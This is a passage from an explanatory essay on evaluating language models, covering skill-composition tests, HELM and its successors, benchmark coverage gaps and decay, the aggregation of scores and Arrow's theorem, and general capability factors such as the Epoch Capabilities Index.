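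That is encouraging for anyone who can't test every combination, but the regression estimates the rate of decline from replies that had to meet several requirements together. Scores on prompts with one requirement don't provide that rate, so this isn't a prediction from separate benchmarks.

### Practising skills one at a time

Most requirements that a program can check in a text are simple. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem, tested harder combinations. A program randomly picked a topic from a list of 100 and a few language skills from a list of 101, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of argument. The model then had to use all the skills in a short text on the topic. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The test is hard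 for people too, and the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to combine four skills.

GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, but three were too many for most of the models. Scores on a popular leaderboard, made up of separate academic tests, didn't reliably predict the results. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the leaderboard but below it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their models for the leaderboard. Another possible reason is that academic questions and creative writing call for different skills, in which case the reversal may have had little to do with combining skills.

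A later experiment separates these explanations by testing the same skills singly and together. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on short texts written by GPT-4. They trained one copy only on texts that used a single skill, and another also on texts that combined two or three. The table shows how often each version earned full marks for texts using other kinds of skill, such as logic and common sense, that were absent from the combined training texts. The figures in brackets come from multiplying the single-skill rate by itself.

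| Version of the model | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 46% | 28% (21%) | 4% (10%) |
| Trained on single skills | 87% | 43% (76%) | 5% (66%) |
| Trained on combinations too | 96% | 78% (92%) | 37% (88%) |

Training on single skills raised the single-skill score from 46% to 87%. The product rule would then predict 66% for three skills, but the actual score rose only from 4% to 5%. If the model had kept its 87% success rate on each skill when combining two, it would have scored at least 74%, however the failures overlapped. It scored 43%, so it must have become worse at the individual skills when it had to use them together.

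Training on combinations raised the single-skill score by only another 9 points but raised the three-skill score to 37%. Since the model had never been trained on combinations of these particular skills, it seems to have learned something about combining skills in general.

Length limits make the comparison a little unfair, because the model had only one sentence whether it had to show one skill or two. GPT-4 both wrote the training examples and graded the texts, but the main findings held up when Zhao and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the grader. Neither issue explains why the versions trained on single skills and on combinations, which faced the same limits, differed so much more on three skills than on one.

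### How predictable is the loss?

If combining skills lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, an evaluator could measure the drop once and subtract it from the separate scores. The Skill²-Bench results partly support this. The average drop was 7.6 points, and subtracting it from each model's single-skill accuracy predicts its mixed-task accuracy with an average error of 1.8 points and a maximum error of 5. The twelve models also rank in almost the same order on single-skill and mixed tasks. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places, and their single-skill accuracies differ by 0.3 points. On ManyIFEval, too, the models that followed individual requirements best most often met all of them.

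This is evidence in favor of separate benchmarks, especially for ranking models. But Skill²-Bench makes prediction easy because its single-skill questions come from the same sources as the steps in its mixed tasks, and the models' accuracies ranged widely, from 14% to 82%. Prediction is harder when models have similar scores. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly level on GSM8K, so a fixed correction would have predicted nearly equal results on the chained problems.

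Training can also make scores on separate skills a worse predictor of combined performance. Gemma 2 27B kept improving on GSM8K while getting worse at chained problems, and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat learned many single skills without learning to use three together. In both cases, the training resembled the test of separate skills. Developers have good reason to train for well-known benchmarks, so a correction measured on one generation of models may not work for the next.

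The evaluator would therefore have to keep measuring the loss on new models, using tasks that combine skills. ManyIFEval suggests that a few hundred samples might be enough when a program can check every requirement. Even a test that small is the kind of composite test that the separate scores were supposed to replace.

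## Can the problem be solved by adding more benchmarks and metrics?

If separate scores don't reliably predict combined performance, an evaluator could add more tasks, more metrics for each task, and more combinations. A group at Stanford University tried something close to this in 2022 with HELM, and HELM's later versions show which parts of the plan are hard to sustain.

### HELM's grid and its cost

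Most earlier benchmark collections started from existing datasets. Liang and colleagues instead started with a list of the uses and qualities they would ideally measure, then chose a manageable subset. They call each use a scenario, meaning a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions about books in English.

HELM's core grid combines 16 scenarios with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness across dialects, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. They also ran 26 additional specialised scenarios, and tested 30 models in total.

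| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Runs (one model on one scenario) | 4,939 |
| Queries | 17.4 million |
| Tokens | 12.2 billion |
| Fees for commercial models | \$38,001 |
| Computing time for open models | about 19,500 GPU hours |

Before HELM, developers chose their own tests, so the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model didn't share a single dataset in their original papers. HELM fixed this by raising the average to 96.0% and using the same prompts for every model.

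The extra metrics also revealed failures that accuracy alone would have missed. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. When Liang and colleagues altered the questions to test robustness, its accuracy fell to 38.9%.

For a project of this size, \$38,001 is not much money. Deciding what to test was the harder problem. Liang and colleagues write that nobody can consider every scenario or every quality that matters, and they list HELM's gaps, such as core scenarios that were all in English. They also accept that the importance of each quality depends on the scenario, since speed may matter more in a mobile app than elsewhere. This is a large part of the argument that the FLASK paper made a year later. Liang and colleagues drew the milder conclusion that evaluators should state their gaps openly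 and keep adding to the grid.

### Fewer metrics, and model judges

In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues replaced the original HELM, which they described as "quite heavyweight", with *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark that covers only capabilities.

| Version | Scenarios | Metrics | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 16 core | up to seven kinds per scenario | mean win rate |
| HELM Lite (2023) | 9 | one main accuracy metric each | mean win rate |
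| HELM Capabilities (2025) | 5 | one each, two of them from model judges | mean score |

HELM Lite reasonably saves work by dropping robustness and fairness scores, which had correlated strongly with accuracy. This does little harm to a ranking, though it would hide a collapse like TNLG v2's. HELM Lite also drops calibration, because many developers of newer models had stopped revealing the probabilities needed to calculate it. Evaluators can therefore lose a metric they want and know how to compute because a company changes its product.

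HELM Lite doesn't test open-ended instructions. Its free-text answers are mostly short, so Liang and colleagues still consider word-overlap metrics meaningful for them. These metrics also penalize answers in the wrong format, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it was worse at following the instructions.

HELM Capabilities added open-ended replies to the main leaderboard in March 2025. Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, chose one benchmark each for general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. The dialogue benchmark, WildBench, consists of real users' requests, each with its own checklist. For a request to compare the growth of the digital economies of Hungary and Indonesia, one checklist item is whether the reply includes a table comparing the two countries over the right years. Three language models grade each reply against its checklist, and the score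 is the average of their grades. Three judges also decide whether each mathematics answer is equivalent to the stored answer.

HELM therefore adopted criteria written for each request to cover open-ended requests, an approach close to FLASK's proposal. A year earlier, the evaluation framework *Eureka* (2024) had similarly argued that a fixed formula no longer works as a metric for many capabilities, partly because evaluators have to clean up and extract answers in ways that are often specific to one model.

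Judges also need maintenance. The original grading prompt for the mathematics benchmark was long, and Stanford CRFM found that it made judges more likely to misread long wrong answers. If a judge returned its verdict in the wrong format, a correct answer could also count as wrong. Using three judges limits the effect of any one judge's errors but triples the number of grading calls.

HELM's coverage is now spread across separate leaderboards. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five safety benchmarks covering six kinds of risk. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) has seven benchmarks, one of them graded by a model. The project's front page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* (Stanford CRFM), lists others for medicine, finance, images and audio. Each leaderboard suits people interested in its subject, but no single one would cover a request that combines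 medicine, Arabic and safety.

HELM's leaderboards stopped receiving new evaluations on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, though volunteers will maintain the software as best they can. The change shows that a broad benchmark needs people to keep maintaining it. The policy mentions the maintainers' lack of time and warns that scenarios may break as companies change their interfaces and withdraw models. It doesn't suggest that the method failed, so the change doesn't refute the method.

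### How many kinds of instruction are there?

If each instruction needs three skills, FLASK's skills, domains and levels of difficulty produce 11,000 combinations, far more than HELM's 112 pairs. FLASK has only 1,740 items, so at least 84% of these combinations have none.

A useful score for one cell requires far more than one item. If a model's true success rate in a cell is 80%, a random sample of 100 requests will usually give a figure between 72% and 88%. A hundred items per cell would total 1.1 million, and running 30 models on them would take 33 million queries, less than twice as many as HELM used. The replies would be longer, which would raise the cost, but a large laboratory could afford it.

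Writing the items is the harder part. At ten minutes each, 1.1 million items would take one person about a century of full-time work, not counting the time needed to decide what a good reply to each would be. Models can write items much faster, but then somebody has to check them.

The number of cells also depends on how many distinctions the evaluator makes. Adding twenty languages turns 11,000 cells into 220,000. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) connects this to the "curse of dimensionality", the rule that the samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, three dimensions give a thousand cells and six give a million. People can also combine tasks in ways that no scheme anticipates, such as Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin.

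### Why most cells can stay empty

None of this matters to an evaluator who only wants an overall average. The precision of an average depends on the number of items in the sample and hardly at all on the number of cells they came from. If the 1,740 items were a random sample of user requests, and a model succeeded on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, whether there were 11,000 cells or 11 million. Opinion polls also estimate averages without covering every combination of age, income and postcode.

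However, the average describes only the mix of requests in the sample. A law firm and a primary school send different requests, so each would need its own sample. The evaluator also has to score the response to every request in that sample, and fixed metrics had difficulty doing this for the savings request.

Someone who needs results for individual cells can still avoid filling them all if performance varies smoothly, so that results in some cells predict results in others. A simple version gives each skill, domain and level its own fixed effect. If $P$ is the chance of a good reply to an instruction that needs the set of skills $S$, in domain $d$ and at level $l$, then

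$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i + \gamma_d + \delta_l$$

When every instruction needs exactly three skills, this formula has only 25 independent numbers to estimate, so 1,740 items provide about 70 for each. The evaluator could also add a bonus or penalty for each pair of skills, in case skills such as arithmetic and brevity interfere with each other. The formula would then have 79 numbers to estimate, with about 22 items for each. Assuming smoothness therefore makes an otherwise impossible estimation task a fairly ordinary statistical problem.

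There is decent evidence that performance is predictable in this way. In June 2025, Stanford CRFM reported results from an even simpler formula, the Rasch model, which gives each language model one ability $\theta$ and each question one difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The researchers fitted it to 183 models' answers to more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on results they had held back. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

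Once the difficulty of each question is known, a program can choose questions to suit the model it is testing, skipping those too easy or too hard to reveal much about the model's ability. Over the first 200 questions from Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic comments, this method estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B much more accurately than choosing questions at random. The demonstration covered one model and one dataset. The method also saves work only on questions that many models have already answered, because the difficulty of a new kind of request is unknown.

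ManyIFEval also gives smoothness some support, because success rates fell so regularly that results for up to nine requirements predicted the result for ten. But after training on single skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat succeeded on 87% of single-skill texts and only 5% of three-skill texts. An evaluator would have to include some combinations in the sample to notice this drop.

Smoothing also hides local failures. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that turned 737 buses into 738 made this mistake mainly when the answer was a prime number, and no plausible list of skills, domains and levels has a category for prime answers. Similarly, Burden argues that nobody can know in advance whether a new kind of task will produce an unsafe response. A smooth estimate is good enough to compare two models' average quality, but it is much weaker evidence that neither model has a dangerous local failure.

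### The items that existing benchmarks lack

An empty cell can be predicted from its neighbours only if some of them contain test items. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) examined how well existing benchmarks provide such neighbours. BenchBrowser is a search tool for 70,000 test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user describes an intended use in ordinary language, and the program rewrites the description as sample test questions and retrieves the items closest in meaning. A language model then removes the obviously irrelevant ones.

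Diddee and colleagues looked for gaps by taking 20 broad abilities and changing one detail at a time, such as the programming language or a story's genre. The table shows the share of retrieved items that a model judge rated fully relevant.

| "Write a function in ..." | Relevant | "Write a story" in the genre ... | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.7% | Fantasy | 75.9% |
| C++ | 74.1% | Science fiction | 67.9% |
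| Rust | 47.8% | Mystery | 65.4% |
| JavaScript | 34.6% | Romance | 62.5% |
| Java | 28.6% | Horror | 58.3% |
| Go | 10.0% | Historical fiction | 51.7% |

Java and JavaScript are among the most widely used programming languages, yet benchmark authors have written far less for them than for Python. A team that works in Go and picks a model by its "coding" score is relying mostly on evidence about other languages. That may be fine if skill in Python carries over to Go, but the team can't tell from the benchmarks whether it does.

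The percentages measure the quality of the search results, so a poor search could make coverage look worse than it is. Diddee and colleagues found the same pattern with a plain keyword search, which makes that explanation less likely. They also asked ten language-technology practitioners to check the judge's ratings in other searches. The practitioners and the judge gave similar average ratings for most kinds of query, though individual practitioners often disagreed about how relevant an item was.

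The retrieved items were less often relevant to everyday uses than to school subjects. For topics such as marketing or law, 89% were at least partly relevant, compared with 56% for specific applications such as tips for winter gardening. Benchmark authors have tended to write tests for subjects that already have exams.

More benchmarks would fill these gaps, but they can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models' rankings on established benchmarks with their rankings on items the search tool retrieved for the same use. Some rankings matched well and others partly reversed. Models that ranked at the top of a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on items about the religion from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses how a passage continues.

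Benchmark items can share a topic with a user's request but test a different ability. One HellaSwag item begins "How to learn about ancient hinduism", but continuing that passage sensibly takes little knowledge of Hindu gods. In another case, a search for "solving puzzles" matched questions about the order of coloured objects on a desk with a user's request for help with a first crossword. An evaluator who collects every benchmark labelled "puzzles" gets a larger sample of several different abilities, and somebody still has to read the items to find out which of those abilities matter.

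### Keeping old benchmarks usable

Evaluators also have to keep adding benchmarks, because existing ones become less useful over time. On GSM8K, leading models score close to the maximum, test questions have leaked into training data, and errors in the answer key account for a growing share of the answers still marked wrong.

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly this can happen even to a carefully checked benchmark. It asks models to fix 500 real problems in the code of open-source Python projects, and software tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after having software developers screen an older version for unfair problems. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited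 rejected correct solutions.

A software test can reject a correct solution, much as exact match rejects "\$7.00". For example, the test might call a new function by the name the original programmer chose, even though that name doesn't appear in the problem description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. When scores are low, such cases hardly affect the ranking. Once the leading models solve nearly all the other problems, a model can outscore the others mainly by remembering the original solutions to these, so the benchmark starts to reward contamination.

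HELM's own list of scenarios turned over about as fast. None of the nine scenarios in HELM Lite remained in HELM Capabilities fifteen months later, although the newer list included harder successors to two of them, MMLU-Pro for MMLU's exam questions and Omni-MATH for MATH.

An evaluator who maintains $K$ benchmarks, each useful for $T$ years, has to replace $K/T$ of them a year. If HELM's original 42 scenarios each stayed useful for two years, the evaluator would need 21 new benchmarks a year to maintain the same coverage, and twice as many to maintain double the coverage. Each replacement also interrupts the record of results over time, because scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one.

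Different evaluators' scores may not be comparable even on the same benchmark. In the HELM Capabilities report, Stanford CRFM collected published MMLU-Pro scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B: 0.514 on one leaderboard, 0.553 on HELM, 0.581 from Alibaba and 0.716 on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Differences in prompts and in the rules for extracting answers can produce such gaps, so somebody has to rerun every model under the same conditions whenever the list of benchmarks changes.

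Fresh questions solve part of the problem, but any score that developers care about also needs some protection from gaming. Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep typing new requests, so developers can't train on future questions. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers had privately tested models on the site and published only selected scores. It concludes that these practices, along with unequal access to Arena's data, led to overfitting to Arena rather than general improvement in the models.

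### Adding up unlike scores

Even an evaluator with the staff for all this ends up with a long table, but most readers want to know which model is best. With 30 models and 98 scenario-metric pairs, HELM's table could hold up to 2,940 numbers.

Benchmarks measure in different units, which is a problem for the obvious summary, an average. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published a leaderboard for very long inputs that averages five scores for each model. The scores are exact match on multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L on summaries of novels, a string-matching rule on two sets of short-answer questions, and text similarity on a task that asks the model to reproduce an earlier passage. The ROUGE-L scores range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, range from 0.35 to 0.70.

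Each task counts for a fifth of the average, so going from worst to best at summaries adds 0.013 to a model's average, while the same climb on HotPotQA adds 0.07. Llama 4 Scout scored highest of the eleven models on summaries and came eighth overall. If it had scored lowest on summaries, it would still have come eighth. The five weights are equal on paper, but the summaries have almost no influence on the ranking. (Given how badly ROUGE-L judges summaries, this may be for the best.)

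HELM Lite avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the scores. Liang and colleagues consider it "dubious semantically" to average different metrics, so they use the mean win rate. For each benchmark, this is the share of the other models that a model beats, which they then average over benchmarks. If $s_b(m)$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, and there are $K$ benchmarks and $n$ models, then

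$$\text{MWR}(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m' \neq m}\mathbf{1}\big[s_b(m) > s_b(m')\big]$$

Mean win rate removes the problem of differing units, but it makes the ranking depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A beats model B on benchmarks 1 and 2 and loses to it on benchmark 3. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Then models C and D are added. Both rank below A and B on benchmarks 1 and 2, but on benchmark 3 they rank below B and above A. A's mean win rate stays at 0.67 while B's rises to 0.78, so B now ranks above A even though neither model's benchmark scores have changed.

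| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 0.67 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 0.78 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 0.44 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 0.11 |

B now leads by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two of the three benchmarks. Both beat the new models on benchmarks 1 and 2, but only B beats them on benchmark 3, so B gains more wins than A when they are added. A developer could exploit this by submitting a few weak models that its own model beats on more benchmarks than a rival does.

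Stanford CRFM dropped the mean win rate for HELM Capabilities in 2025, partly because it depends on the set of models and partly because tiny score differences can change it. The new version goes back to averaging scores, even though they have different units. WildBench grades run from 1 to 10, for instance, so HELM Capabilities converts a grade of 7 to 0.67 and averages that with percentages of correct answers, as if the two meant the same thing.

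The choice affects real rankings. The next table shows the top five models on the long-input leaderboard, with mean win rates calculated from the published scores (a tie counts as half a win).

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

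GPT-4.1 ranks first either way, but GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. Removing a sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, would leave Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash exactly tied on mean win rate. With only 100 items per task, the small gaps in the average may well be noise, so neither ranking of these four models is very reliable.

### Arrow's theorem

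No cleverer way of counting wins would remove the difficulty altogether. If each benchmark is a voter and each model a candidate, combining the rankings is an election, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections. With three or more candidates, no rule that turns the voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
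- It places A above B if every voter does.
- It orders A and B using only how each voter ranks those two.
- It doesn't simply copy one voter every time.

The mean win rate breaks the condition that only the voters' rankings of A and B should matter, which is why C and D could reverse the result. An evaluator could meet that condition by comparing models in pairs and picking the one that wins on more benchmarks. A would then always beat B, whichever other models were included. But if three benchmarks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two benchmarks to one, so there is no consistent ranking.

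Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of each difference as well as the order. But averaging assumes that one point on one benchmark is worth one point on another. The theorem also guarantees a problem only for some sets of rankings, and the problem is rare when benchmarks mostly agree. For example, if model A is ahead of model B on every benchmark, A's mean win rate can't fall below B's, since A beats every model that B beats.

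In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each, they measured diversity (how much model rankings differ between its tasks) and sensitivity (how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding other models). The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, and many of the overall rankings were very unstable.

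Adding more benchmarks involves a trade-off between new information and a stable ranking. A new benchmark that ranks models just as the old ones do leaves the overall ranking stable but adds little information. One that covers a neglected ability is worth adding mainly because it might rank the models differently, but such disagreement makes the combined ranking unstable.

An evaluator with a particular job in mind can avoid much of this by choosing a few relevant benchmarks and weighting them. A hospital might give most of the weight to medical accuracy, require a minimum safety score, and ignore poetry. Leaderboard designers can't make those choices for a reader whose next request could be anything. Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities overall but was the best model on only one of its five benchmarks, Olympiad-level mathematics.

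## If benchmark scores rise and fall together, is a fixed set enough?

Benchmark scores are more strongly correlated than close races on leaderboards suggest. A model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding and science too, and the best reply to the FLASK argument relies on this correlation. If nearly every existing test ranks models in the same order, a new test of explaining vaccines to ten-year-olds would probably do the same, so nobody would need to write it. A few dozen cheap exact-match tests would give the ranking, and most of the 11,000 combinations of skill, domain and difficulty could go untested.

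### What a correlation of 0.7 looks like

Two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 1 if they put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If there are $n$ models and no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is an invented example with five models.

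| Model | Mathematics rank | Coding rank | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. The two weakest models rank the same in both subjects, but the best model at mathematics isn't the best at coding.

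Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the method give the number of benchmarks as 15 and swap the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

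Scores on a coding test predict how models rank in mathematics nearly as well as scores on another mathematics test do. If each benchmark measured a separate skill, correlations between categories should be much lower than correlations within them.

### From many scores to one

Principal component analysis reduces a table of scores to a few numbers per model. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture the remaining variation. In the example, that first sum is the sum of the two ranks, which accounts for 85% of the variation. The difference between the ranks accounts for the other 15%.

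If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the share of variation that the main component captures is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

When $r$ is 0.7, the share is 85% for two benchmarks, 76% for five and 73% for ten. A short list of benchmarks therefore gives a higher share than a long one, even if the benchmarks in both lists are equally correlated.

Researchers call a dominant component a general factor if every benchmark contributes to it positively. The idea comes from psychology, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for the same pattern in models from a public repository, after removing near-duplicates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) did so with more recent benchmarks,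 and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did so with a small set of well-known models that had complete results.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance. The three figures for models are all well above that range, though they aren't directly comparable because the studies used lists of different lengths and somewhat different methods.

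Part of the reason may be that the tests are more alike. Most of Ilić and Gignac's tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and none tested spatial ability. But two tests can correlate weakly even when they measure the same skill. The lowest correlation in their study, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions with only 51 and 41 items, so chance probably had a large effect on the scores.

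### Forty benchmarks on one scale

If one number describes most of the differences between models, an evaluator could estimate that number and publish it. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

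$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose several models are tested on both A and B, and score about 90% on A and 30% on B. B must be harder, so a model that scores 50% on B is probably stronger than one that scores 50% on A. Models tested on both benchmarks matter because most results are missing. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible total.

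The index sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2, the predicted scores would be 40% and 66%. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, so the index, unlike a plain average, doesn't treat a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on every other.

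Ho and colleagues checked the scale against time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than using the average for every model. Combining the benchmarks removed some of the noise in each one.

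### Predicting results on new tasks

The reply to the FLASK argument works only if a fixed set of benchmarks can predict performance on tasks outside it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this with 77 open models and eight benchmarks. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. The eight benchmarks included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which the FLASK paper uses as examples of separate skills, so scores on these two also vary along very few dimensions.

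For each new task, Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score from its three components, $S_1$ to $S_3$. In most cases, the formula was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3)}}$$

Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from weaker models, then used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which other researchers had called "emergent" because larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. With 47 weaker models, Ruan and colleagues could predict when the other 30 would improve. They published their formulas in May 2024, before testing them on 20 newer models, and the predictions held up well.

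The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of multi-step agent tasks. Those predictions weighted programming scores heavily, while other tasks needed different weights. A fixed set of benchmarks can therefore be enough even if its scores have to be combined differently for different tasks.

However, Ruan and colleagues could estimate the weights for a new task only because they already had some models' scores on it. Unscrambling words is easy to score because it has a right answer. To predict how well models explain compound interest to a 12-year-old, an evaluator would first need a way to score the explanations.

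### Comparing old models with new ones

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose four models from 2022 score 20 or 30 on mathematics and 20 or 30 on writing, with one model for each of the four combinations. The correlation between the two scores is zero. Four models from 2025 have the same pattern with scores of 70 or 80, so their correlation is zero too. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because the newer models are better at both.

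Epoch AI acknowledges that the range of models tested affects its correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. A benchmark with results only for recent models can more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer estimated that release date alone accounted for 47–72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. Subtracting the trend over time reduced the general factor's share from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore accounts for only part of the general factor, since models that do unusually well on one benchmark for their age still tend to do well on the others.

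Another way to limit the effect is to compare only models from the same period, as Krakauer did with four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to developers specialising, for example by training models to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this. With only four models, even unrelated scores would often produce a main component accounting for more than half of the variation. The newest models also score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so small errors have a large effect on their ranking. Krakauer's comparison of seven models in each of the middle two periods,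 using five benchmarks, is more convincing, and there the main component's share fell from 92% to 77%.

Model size has a similar effect to release date, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. His statistical model separates size from capabilities and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

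Correlations calculated across a wide range of models overstate how well one benchmark predicts another among models of roughly similar strength. This matters little to someone choosing between a small model from 2023 and a large one from 2026, but most people choose between current models that are closer in strength.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks from 2023 onwards and found that the general factor captured only about half of the variation in scores. The next component was statistically borderline but had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and low if they were better at understanding video or at very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

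Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number is a simplification, and Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

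Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, although Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

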